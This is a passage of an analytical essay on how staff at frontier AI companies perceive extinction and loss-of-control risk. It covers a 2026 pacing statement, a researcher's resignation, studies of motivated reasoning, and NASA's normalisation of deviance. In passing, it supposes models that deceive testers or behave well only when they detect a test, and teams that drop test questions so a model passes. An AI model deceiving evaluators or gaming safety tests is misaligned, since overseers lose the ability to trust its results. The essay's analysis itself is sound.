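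Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic tied it to its research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Eight weeks earlier, the two had sounded further apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI stressed that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Those positions are compatible, and a request to the US government was consistent with both.

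The first-day list allows a rough comparison of companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reprints staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on the same day:

| Company | First-day signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
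| Google | 191 | 10,219 (DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not counted | – |

The Google rate overstates the rate for DeepMind because it counts signers from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Calculating a rate for Meta would require knowing the size of its AI division. Dividing by Meta's whole workforce of tens of thousands would give a tiny number that mostly reflects how many people there work on advertising and social networks.

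### Why the signing rates are a weak measure of belief

Signing was riskier for employees at some companies than at others, so the signatures don't show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's. An Anthropic employee who signed was joining the chief executive, and an OpenAI employee was agreeing with an official company position. Stan mentions no endorsement from Google or Meta, so their employees had less backing from their employers. Nearly a quarter of all signers withheld their names, which suggests that some people still saw a risk in signing.

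Petitions also spread through friends and colleagues. If equal shares of the staff at Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the statement, but three times as large a share at Anthropic received the link from someone they knew, Anthropic's signing rate would be three times as high. Something like this is plausible because Anthropic is smaller and employs many people who knew one another from AI safety work. The organisers also seem to have focused on well-known people, as thezvi points out.

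The mildness of the request matters most, because even a person who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can want a plan for one. The signers' comments show a wide range of views that a count of signatures doesn't capture. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought an indefinite ban on AI development might soon be urgent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Vie McCoy, a fourth OpenAI signer, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

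The signatures could also understate employees' concern. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants AI development halted, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" a technology that might wipe people out. An employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign for that reason. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff did not sign on the first day, and it is not known how many of them disagreed, had not heard of the statement or were on holiday.

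The list is better evidence that some senior leaders and ordinary staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are concerned about automated AI research, including people outside the safety teams. The signers include alignment researchers, people who train the models, recruiters and an account executive.

The companies' leaders disagree more openly about job losses, another long-term risk, than about loss of control. In May 2026 Olah, the Anthropic co-founder, saw "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a jobs apocalypse unlikely and said he was "delighted to be wrong" about his earlier predictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

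### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after about four months there. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X with more than 150 million views, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people.

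Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. "At OpenAI, many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," he wrote, as quoted by TechSpot. Nolan's account omits "many", which makes the claim apply to all of the staff. Coxon said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake.

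Two senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger did not fully agree, because he believed that Anthropic "is trying its best". Marks, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, possibly in the next few years. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" but carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals.

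Much of this depends on the word "could", since someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance believes that it could happen. By that standard, most of the academics in the large surveys believe it too, as their median estimate was 5 per cent. These Anthropic researchers differ on the timing. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure to the 10 per cent that researchers gave in 2022 for extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control, but that question had no deadline, while Hubinger was speaking about a ten-year period.

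Three people may not know what thousands of their colleagues think. Coxon spent much longer at OpenAI than at Anthropic, so his experience better supports the charge against OpenAI, but it is still one person's impression, formed mostly among the people he worked with. An unnamed researcher who had recently left another company made a similar but weaker claim to CNN, that most people in the field would say there was "some chance of it killing everyone" (quoted on Slashdot).

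OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, and the OpenAI employees who spoke up mostly shared Coxon's alarm. Julie Steele, who works on safety there, wrote that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The best evidence against Coxon's picture of the company predates his post and suggests that Pachocki and Ball understood the risks. Two days before the post, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Ball had warned that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible".

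But Coxon wrote about "many" people at OpenAI, and a chief scientist's essay can't show what engineers several levels below him think. Clark's post gives Coxon some support, because if a vice-president of research first asked in September 2026 whether things were moving too fast, others in the company had probably not asked earlier. The lower signing rate at OpenAI is also consistent with Coxon's claim, though this is weak evidence.

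Reactions outside the companies were more mixed. Hinton again considered an estimate of 10 per cent not unreasonable. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" and trusted the free market, cooperation within industry and engagement with government to limit the harm. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record justified tighter oversight, not panic. An insider's estimate of extinction risk draws partly on models that outsiders have not seen, but it also depends on an argument about future systems, which Marcus can judge as well as Hubinger can.

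### Are senior staff more worried?

Marks also claimed that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If true, this would count against the idea that warnings fail to reach senior staff. It would also contradict a simple reading of the certainty trough, which predicts confident managers and doubtful engineers.

Some evidence supports him. Well-known people are far more common among the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" than among employees in general. The company researcher who praised open discussion also told Field and colleagues that leaders encouraged it. Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press "to sound sensible".

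This pattern could have several causes, however. Senior researchers see unreleased models and internal incident reports, so they may be better informed. They may also have joined earlier, when few people entered the field without strong views about where it would lead. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI partly over safety, so its most senior people were concerned from the start. Or senior people may be freer to speak, and petition organisers have good reason to approach them first, which would make junior engineers with the same fears less visible. Marks works on safety at one company and gave no figures, and confirming the claim would require an anonymous internal survey broken down by rank.

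Meta doesn't fit this pattern. Its chief scientist, its vice-president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk all signed the July statement. Seven weeks later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that competition and legal liability give AI companies enough reason to act individually on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026).

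### What other companies' leaders say

Zuckerberg argues that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to fix misalignment because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", as quoted by Kitson (2026) in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. This incentive works for faults that customers notice, since an assistant that ignores instructions will lose users to one that follows them. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else, such as a company that a rogue agent hacks, or when a model behaves well until it is capable enough to do serious damage. Liability could cover the first case, if the damage is small enough for the lab to pay. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, takes a similar view to Zuckerberg's and wants the industry to "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide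 slowdown*.

Google's leaders sound more worried than Zuckerberg but less urgent than Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Amodei in 2023 in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the underlying risk was fairly high, but that he expected humanity to work together to prevent a catastrophe as the danger became clearer. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 and promised a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control. In making that promise, he treats loss of control as a serious possibility, but one that a company can prevent through design.

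Elon Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20 per cent, above many safety researchers' estimates. He accepted Amodei's September proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies, yet thezvi singled out Musk's company, xAI, as the one conspicuously missing from the July statement. Amodei puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but that may include outcomes short of extinction, so it would be a mistake to use these figures to rank how worried the two men are.

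Evidence about Chinese companies is thinner, and some of it is second-hand. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people on the social network Weibo dismiss the intelligence explosion or think it is years away, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants familiar with Germany and Britain described similar scepticism there, so the contrast may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else. The professor's description doesn't fit every Chinese company. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named artificial superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies should act as society's defenders when it does. Chen was hopeful about the technology but pessimistic about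 its effect on society, and he worried more about jobs and institutions than about machines escaping control.

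## Can pay and career interests change what employees believe?

Many employees of frontier AI companies own shares that will gain value if their company grows fast, so they have a reason to hope that fast growth is safe. Experiments in other fields show that such hopes can change what people sincerely believe. A study of American finance workers before the 2008 crash suggests that insiders can miss a danger even when their own homes are at stake. But none of this research involved AI staff, and some of the most worried people in the industry have a lot of money that depends on its success.

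### Motivated reasoning, wilful ignorance and lying

Imagine an engineer called Omar with $2 million in unvested shares, which he will receive only if he stays at his company. He wants to know whether the company's next model deceives its testers. One internal study found that it does, and another found no sign of it. Omar spends an afternoon on the worrying study, notices that it used few test cases, and sets it aside. He reads the reassuring study in ten minutes and doesn't notice that it used just as few. By evening he sincerely believes that the model doesn't deceive its testers.

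Omar engaged in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of it, in which people ask "Can I believe it?" when they want to believe something and "Must I believe it?" when they don't. Each step feels sensible because a small sample is a real weakness, but Omar made the mistake of looking for that weakness in only one of the studies.

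Moore and Loewenstein also argue that good intentions may not prevent this, because self-interest works quickly and without effort, often outside awareness, while thinking about professional duty takes deliberate work that busy people have less capacity for. In their view, professionals rarely set out to do wrong. They start with small decisions where the rules are unclear, then keep going because stopping would mean admitting that earlier decisions were improper.

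Wilful ignorance is choosing not to learn something because knowing it would bring a duty, a loss or guilt. Omar would be wilfully ignorant if he guessed that the worrying study was bad news and so didn't open it. He would be lying if he read it and accepted its findings, but told a journalist that the tests had found nothing.

Omar might give an outsider the same reassurance in all three cases. One way to tell the cases apart is to pay him for an accurate answer in private. A liar would give his true opinion to earn the money, but a motivated reasoner would give the same wrong answer as before. Several researchers have tried this.

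### Experiments that gave people a side

In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which reduced their real earnings.

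Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony. The others learned them just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and made their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 per cent failed to settle, against 6 per cent of the others. Everyone knew their side while negotiating, so the order would not have mattered if the role affected only how hard people bargained. The researchers had expected this difference, because they thought it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

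If that is right, an engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before joining a company may judge them more fairly than a colleague who first encounters them as a shareholder. But the evidence on timing is shaky. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found that knowing the role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller. They judged the replication a success, although their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

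Spamann (2024) found a strong bias but the opposite pattern in timing. Law students prepared a mock Supreme Court argument and predicted who would win. More than half of those representing the petitioner (the side bringing the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than 20 per cent of those representing the other side. Students playing the judges fell in between. The gap was wider when students learned their roles 30 minutes before the argument than when they learned them five days before, when they had not yet read anything. So reading the evidence before being given a side may not protect people from bias for long.

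Working professionals show the bias too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from the largest American accounting firms five difficult cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved 29 per cent of its accounts, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had reasons to watch for bias. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

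Moore and colleagues used payments for accuracy to test whether people believe their own biased judgements. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company. They gave a public valuation and then a confidential one, which only the experimenters saw. They earned an extra $3 if their confidential valuation was within $3 million of eight professors' valuation of $14 million. The agents' confidential valuations still favoured their own side, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public.

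Engel and Glockner (2014) also found in *Role Induced Bias in Court* that bias persisted when people were offered a substantial payment for accuracy, and after they had left the role. This complicates the term "motivated reasoning", because people who leave a role no longer have its motive. People who argue for one side may build a story that fits all the evidence, and then come to believe it. If so, an engineer who sold every share or moved to a university wouldn't immediately become neutral.

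In earlier work, Babcock and her colleagues found that telling participants about the bias did not reduce it. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had half of a group of 98 business students write down the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award and negotiating. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses was $4,676 among these students, against $21,783 among the rest. Only 4 per cent of their pairs failed to settle, against 35 per cent of the others.

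The effects are large, but the sample was small, at 49 pairs, and some students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Spamann found that the law students' bias persisted after a simple reminder. Still, the results suggest that a company would learn more by asking its engineers to write the best case against a release than by giving them a talk about bias.

### Choosing not to look

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) reports the standard experiment on wilful ignorance. In the basic version, one person chooses how to divide money with a stranger. Option A gives the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and option B gives them $5 each. About three quarters of choosers picked B.

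The researchers then hid the stranger's payments. Choosers still knew that A would give them $6 and B $5, but the stranger's payments were equally likely to be the original ones or the reverse, in which case A was better for both people. Choosers could find out which with one free click, but many did not. When the payments were the original ones, fewer than four in ten picked the fair option, about half the earlier share. Many people who had seemed to care about fairness had only wanted to avoid being knowingly unfair.

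Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result in a double-blind version, which makes it less likely that people were just worried about what the experimenter would think. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 per cent of people avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Being able to avoid it lowered altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

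In an AI company, the equivalent of not clicking would be a product manager who never opens the risk assessment, or a director who doesn't commission one. The comparison is imperfect because the click took a second, whereas a serious study of a model might take months and give an unclear answer. Someone who builds a billing system may also leave the risk assessment unread because it is a colleague's job. There is more reason to suspect someone who has the report, would have to act on it, and finds reasons to put off reading it until after the launch. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that a biased belief is easier to keep when everyone nearby shares it, so colleagues can make this avoidance easier.

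### Did Wall Street see the crash coming?

After the American housing market collapsed in 2007–2009, many people assumed that the bankers who had packaged home loans into securities knew a crash was coming and sold them anyway. The bankers' public statements can't settle whether they knew. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of AIG Financial Products told investors that it was hard to imagine any realistic scenario in which the firm would lose even a dollar on such deals, but he might have said this whether or not he believed it.

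*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined what bankers did with their own homes. A banker who expects a crash might keep selling risky securities for the bonus, but would have no reason to buy a second house at the top of the market. A home is a large part of most families' wealth, so a mistake is expensive.

The researchers took 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice-presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked at similar firms and also received good bonuses in those years. Public records showed what each person had bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

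If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, they increased their exposure to housing, especially by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. The difference was greater in Southern California, where the bubble was larger. Prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 per cent from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by over 40 per cent. Over the decade, the managers' homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of the analysts and lawyers. Many sold the homes soon after buying them, which suggests that they had also expected their high incomes to last.

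This is strong evidence against the idea that the typical manager secretly knew the market would fall. But Cheng and colleagues could not see whether anyone had bet against housing in other ways, though such bets were difficult and costly. The managers' house purchases also reveal little about what they thought of risky loans to poor borrowers, since they were not such borrowers themselves. In emails that emerged in later lawsuits, some of the people issuing the securities called them garbage. A banker could know that a product was bad and still not see that the whole market would fall, much as an AI engineer could know about every fault in a model without expecting a catastrophe.

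The study also doesn't show why the managers were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers had done better with their own homes than the managers had, so some people with relevant knowledge may have been more cautious. Bad incentives could have distorted the managers' beliefs, or the managers could have trusted models based on the assumption that house prices would never fall everywhere at once.

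For AI companies, the result means that a catastrophe could happen without anyone hiding what they knew. Employees could buy houses, have children and plan for retirement because they sincerely believed they were safe, and still be wrong. But these choices would be a poor test of what AI staff believe about extinction, because an engineer who expected it could do very little to protect his family, whereas a banker who expected a housing crash could sell her house.

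### What AI employees have at stake

Technology companies usually grant shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, employees can generally sell only when it arranges a sale. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in one such sale, which valued the company at $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported two months later that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Early employees tend to hold far more shares than recent recruits.

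Anthropic was preparing a public offering in November 2026. A public offering makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, usually after a waiting period. An employee who starts to worry about AI's risks a few months before they can sell has a strong reason to put off thinking about them.

Rival companies also bid for the same people. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered members of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people were getting offers that large. Competing offers make it cheaper to leave an employer, because the new one may replace the lost shares. But most of the bidders are other AI companies, so someone who moves between them still profits from rapid AI development, and leaving the industry altogether costs much more than switching employers.

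An AI company's shares are worth most if AI becomes extremely powerful soon and the company can control it. It is therefore convenient for a shareholder to believe that progress will be fast and the risk manageable. Someone who thought AI was mostly hype would have little reason to hold the shares. This could help explain why the company researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues were more confident about rapid progress than academics, although the company researchers' view has since held up well.

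### Ten dollars for being right

An employee who dies in an AI catastrophe loses everything, so it might seem that self-interest gives AI staff a powerful reason to get the risk right. The arithmetic shows otherwise. Suppose that Omar values his own life at $10 million, and that his view of the danger affects what the company does just enough to change the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. For him personally, an accurate view is worth

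$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $10.

His unvested shares are worth $2 million. His view would have to change the chance of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points for his own safety to matter as much to him as the shares. A chief executive might conceivably have that much influence, but one engineer among thousands almost certainly doesn't. The finance managers misjudged the housing market even though they had a far better reason to be accurate, since each bore the full loss on a badly timed house purchase.

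The calculation depends on Omar being selfish. A one-in-a-million change in the chance that 8 billion people die changes the expected number of deaths by 8,000. If Omar would give up $250 to save a stranger, those lives matter as much to him as his shares. People who care even slightly about humanity therefore have a strong reason to think carefully about the risk, as long as they remember how many people it could affect.

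Also, Omar would lose the $2 million only if changing his mind made him leave, and then only the part that another job didn't replace. He could become very worried and stay, as many people at Anthropic have done. The example shows that if Omar starts to drift towards a comfortable belief, he will have little to gain from correcting himself, but it doesn't prove that he will deceive himself.

### How well does this apply to AI companies?

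The people in the experiments were mostly students who had spent about an hour on an unfamiliar problem. AI researchers have years of experience and colleagues who challenge them, which could make them less biased, but they also have years to grow attached to a project. Their bias may not grow in line with their pay, since a classroom role alone was enough to make Spamann's law students disagree sharply.

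The alarmed insiders are hard to explain if money simply silences worry. Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger have given some of the highest public estimates of risk, though both work at a company whose success would benefit them. If Samuel Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people with the largest shareholdings may well be the most worried.

But money could affect a later step in their reasoning. An employee may accept that AI could kill everyone and then conclude that it is better for her company to build it than for a less careful rival to do so. She can then keep her shares while still fearing AI. That conclusion might be correct even though it is convenient. But it deserves the scrutiny Omar gave the worrying study, and a shareholder has less reason than most people to provide it.

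Some employees have acted against their financial interest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 prepared to lose shares that he put at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, because he would not sign an agreement restricting criticism of the company. Jacob Coxon presumably also gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic. They show that money doesn't decide everyone's beliefs, but people like them are few and unusual. An employee whose doubts faded as his shares rose in value would have no reason to resign publicly over those doubts, and might not remember them.

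The surveys by Grace, O'Donovan and their colleagues give little evidence that pay and career interests have a large effect on beliefs across the industry. Where industry researchers seemed less worried than academics, the reason could be their pay or a better knowledge of what the systems can't do. Most of these industry researchers probably owned no shares in a frontier company, so neither survey is a good test of whether financial interests change beliefs.

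Critics and safety researchers also have incentives. A safety researcher's salary may depend on donors who think the danger is severe. An author who predicts disaster sells fewer books if the danger turns out to be small, and an academic who has called AI overhyped for ten years has a reputation to protect. The experiments apply to all of these people, since the plaintiffs and the defendants were both biased. Someone whose job is to find dangerous behaviour will probably come to see more of it, and someone whose job is to launch products will probably see less. Company shares differ from these other incentives mainly in their size and in being held by the people who decide whether to release a model.

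### Telling bias from honest disagreement

Being well paid doesn't show that someone is wrong. An engineer with $2 million in shares and a professor with none might disagree because the engineer is biased, because the professor is, or because they have seen different evidence. There are better ways to test for bias, though most would need the companies' cooperation.

The value of a person's shares depends partly on luck. Two engineers with similar views might join the same company three months apart, one just before its valuation doubles and one just after, and end up with shares worth very different amounts. If a confidential survey of many such engineers found that the earlier joiners became steadily less worried than the later ones, pay would be a likely cause. If the two groups' views stayed alike, that would count against a large effect. Surveying the same people again after they had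 sold their shares would show whether any bias faded. Engel and Glockner's results give some reason to doubt that it would.

Predictions that can soon be checked would also help. A company could pay staff for accurate private forecasts of, say, how often a new model will break its safety rules in the month after release. If employees with large shareholdings kept predicting fewer violations than occurred, while outsiders with the same information did not, those employees would probably be biased. This would show whose judgement to trust less on closely related questions, though it wouldn't settle who is right about extinction.

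A researcher could also test directly for Omar's mistake. She would write two versions of a short safety study with the same flaw in the method, one concluding that a model is dangerous and the other that it is safe. She would then give company employees and safety campaigners one version each, chosen at random. People who judge evidence fairly should find the flaw equally often in both versions. If employees mostly caught it in the alarming version and campaigners mostly caught it in the reassuring one, that would suggest both groups examine a study more critically when its conclusion is unwelcome.

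## How can a company miss a danger that some of its staff can see?

Ruth, the tester whose nine-page report shrank to one line on a list, judged the evidence well, and nobody above her lied. A company can miss a danger this way even if all its employees are honest and unbiased. The best-known study of how this happens is about the space shuttle.

### How NASA came to accept a known fault

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How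 the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to write about misconduct at NASA because the official inquiry had left her with a picture of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine. When she read the original records, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures and that the inquiry had misunderstood its managers' technical language. She published her account in 1996 and summarised it in a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Two of her ideas apply well beyond NASA.

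Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. The boosters' design allowed no erosion of the O-rings, but erosion appeared on the second shuttle flight. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could survive more, and approved further flights. Each decision set the standard by which the next one looked reasonable. Some flights came back with little or no damage, so the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When the damage was unusually bad, they attributed it to rare conditions. Eventually erosion became so common that it seemed to be part of how the shuttle worked, and NASA moved it to a lower official risk category.

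Structural secrecy occurs when division of labour and reporting lines prevent one part of an organisation from understanding a danger known in another, even if nobody hides anything. NASA's top administrators relied on project teams for technical analysis, so once those teams had classed erosion as acceptable, the administrators received that judgement. Before each launch, NASA held a four-level review in which people were meant to challenge one another's risk assessments, but the reviewers relied on the same analysis. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and could not run their own tests. An outside panel was independent but visited rarely. NASA also kept a list of critical items, but it had grown so long that each entry seemed less serious.

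On the night before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold on a conference call. Engineers normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but this time managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data. Some people with relevant information did not feel able to speak, and nobody had told the safety staff about the call.

NASA made many changes afterwards, but the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. NASA had expected from the design stage to replace damaged heat-shield tiles, so foam damage, unlike the O-ring erosion, seemed routine from the start. When foam damaged tiles on the first shuttle flight in 1981, NASA classed it as a maintenance problem, not a danger. After the 2003 strike, engineers tried to get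 satellite images of Columbia's wing, but managers blocked the requests because they hadn't gone through the proper channels. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing another seven people.

Vaughan warns against judging these decisions by what people learned later. Every shuttle mission had faults in many parts, so NASA could not have flown if every fault had stopped a launch. The warnings that came before famous disasters are also a biased sample, because few people study an engineer who objected to a launch that then went well.

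### How far does AI development resemble the shuttle programme?

AI models, like space shuttles, always have faults. Suppose a tester reports that a new model deceived its user in 2 per cent of trials, and a colleague points out that the previous model did so in 3 per cent. The new model is better, but comparisons like this could also lead a company to regard some deception as normal.

Release schedules create similar pressure. NASA stopped shuttle flights for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but did not make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. An AI company would probably delay a model that gave clear instructions for a biological weapon. It has more reason to go ahead with the release when the problem is a strange pattern that would take three months to understand. Microsoft has described the pace of its own chatbot's release as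 "frantic", according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas.

Work on a large model is split between teams. One group may train it, another test it and a third write the safety report, before executives approve the release. Each summary can leave out doubts that were in the previous one. A tester might write that she found no sign of a dangerous ability but had only four days to look, and an executive may later read only that the model passed.

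A model can also pass because somebody changes the test. A company might decide not to release any model that gives dangerous answers to more than 5 per cent of test questions, then find that its new model scores 6 per cent. If the team decides that several questions were unfair and removes them, the score might fall to 4.8 per cent. The team may be right, but nobody would have looked for unfair questions if the first score had been 4 per cent, so mistakes that make a model look safe would go uncorrected.

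Something similar happens in tests for discrimination. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant. They then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair.

AI companies also differ from NASA in that they have no agreed specification for how often a model may deceive people. The shuttle's designers had specified that the O-rings should not erode, so anyone who checked the specification could see that erosion meant something had gone wrong. AI companies write their own limits in their safety frameworks and can revise them, although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

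AI developers can also learn more before a launch. NASA's engineers could examine the O-rings only after a shuttle returned, whereas a developer can run a model thousands of times before releasing it and monitor it afterwards. This helps a lot with ordinary faults, but less if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

The largest difference between NASA and the AI companies is what their leaders know. NASA's administrators did not realise how serious the O-ring problem was. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all warned in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, so structural secrecy can't explain why their companies keep building it. But it could still hide particular findings from them. A chief executive who thinks AI has a 25 per cent chance of ending very badly may not know that a model due out in three days has failed an important test.

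An auditor could check whether testers' serious findings reach executives. She would choose twenty from the testers' records and ask the executives who approved the affected releases to describe each one. If most of them couldn't, the findings weren't reaching them. If they could, the company would need to explain why it had gone ahead with the releases.

### When everyone has heard the bad news

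A warning can reach everyone and still change nothing. The economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model of how this could happen among people who all receive the same bad news at the same time (Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*). They work on a joint project, and each person chooses whether to put in effort (1) or not (0). The project eventually gives each of them

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort].

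Here θ (theta) is how good the project is, and it can be negative. The share of the payoff that depends on a person's own effort is α (alpha), so if α is small, each person's payoff depends mostly on what colleagues do. Effort is also a burden to the person who makes it. People feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome, and s measures how much those feelings matter to them compared with the outcome itself.

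When bad news about the project arrives, each person can face it or deny it. Facing it means stopping work and living with the dread of what is coming. Someone who denies it forgets the news or explains it away, keeps working and feels hopeful for a while, but later suffers from the mistake.

Whether it is better to face bad news about a project or deny it depends on what colleagues do. If they keep working on a harmful project, they make the future worse for everyone. The truth becomes more painful to accept, so denial becomes more tempting and spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The opposite happens when effort on a disappointing project is still useful. If some members of a team with a mediocre but harmless product stay too optimistic, their extra work will increase sales. That makes the bad news less bad, so the others find it easier to face.

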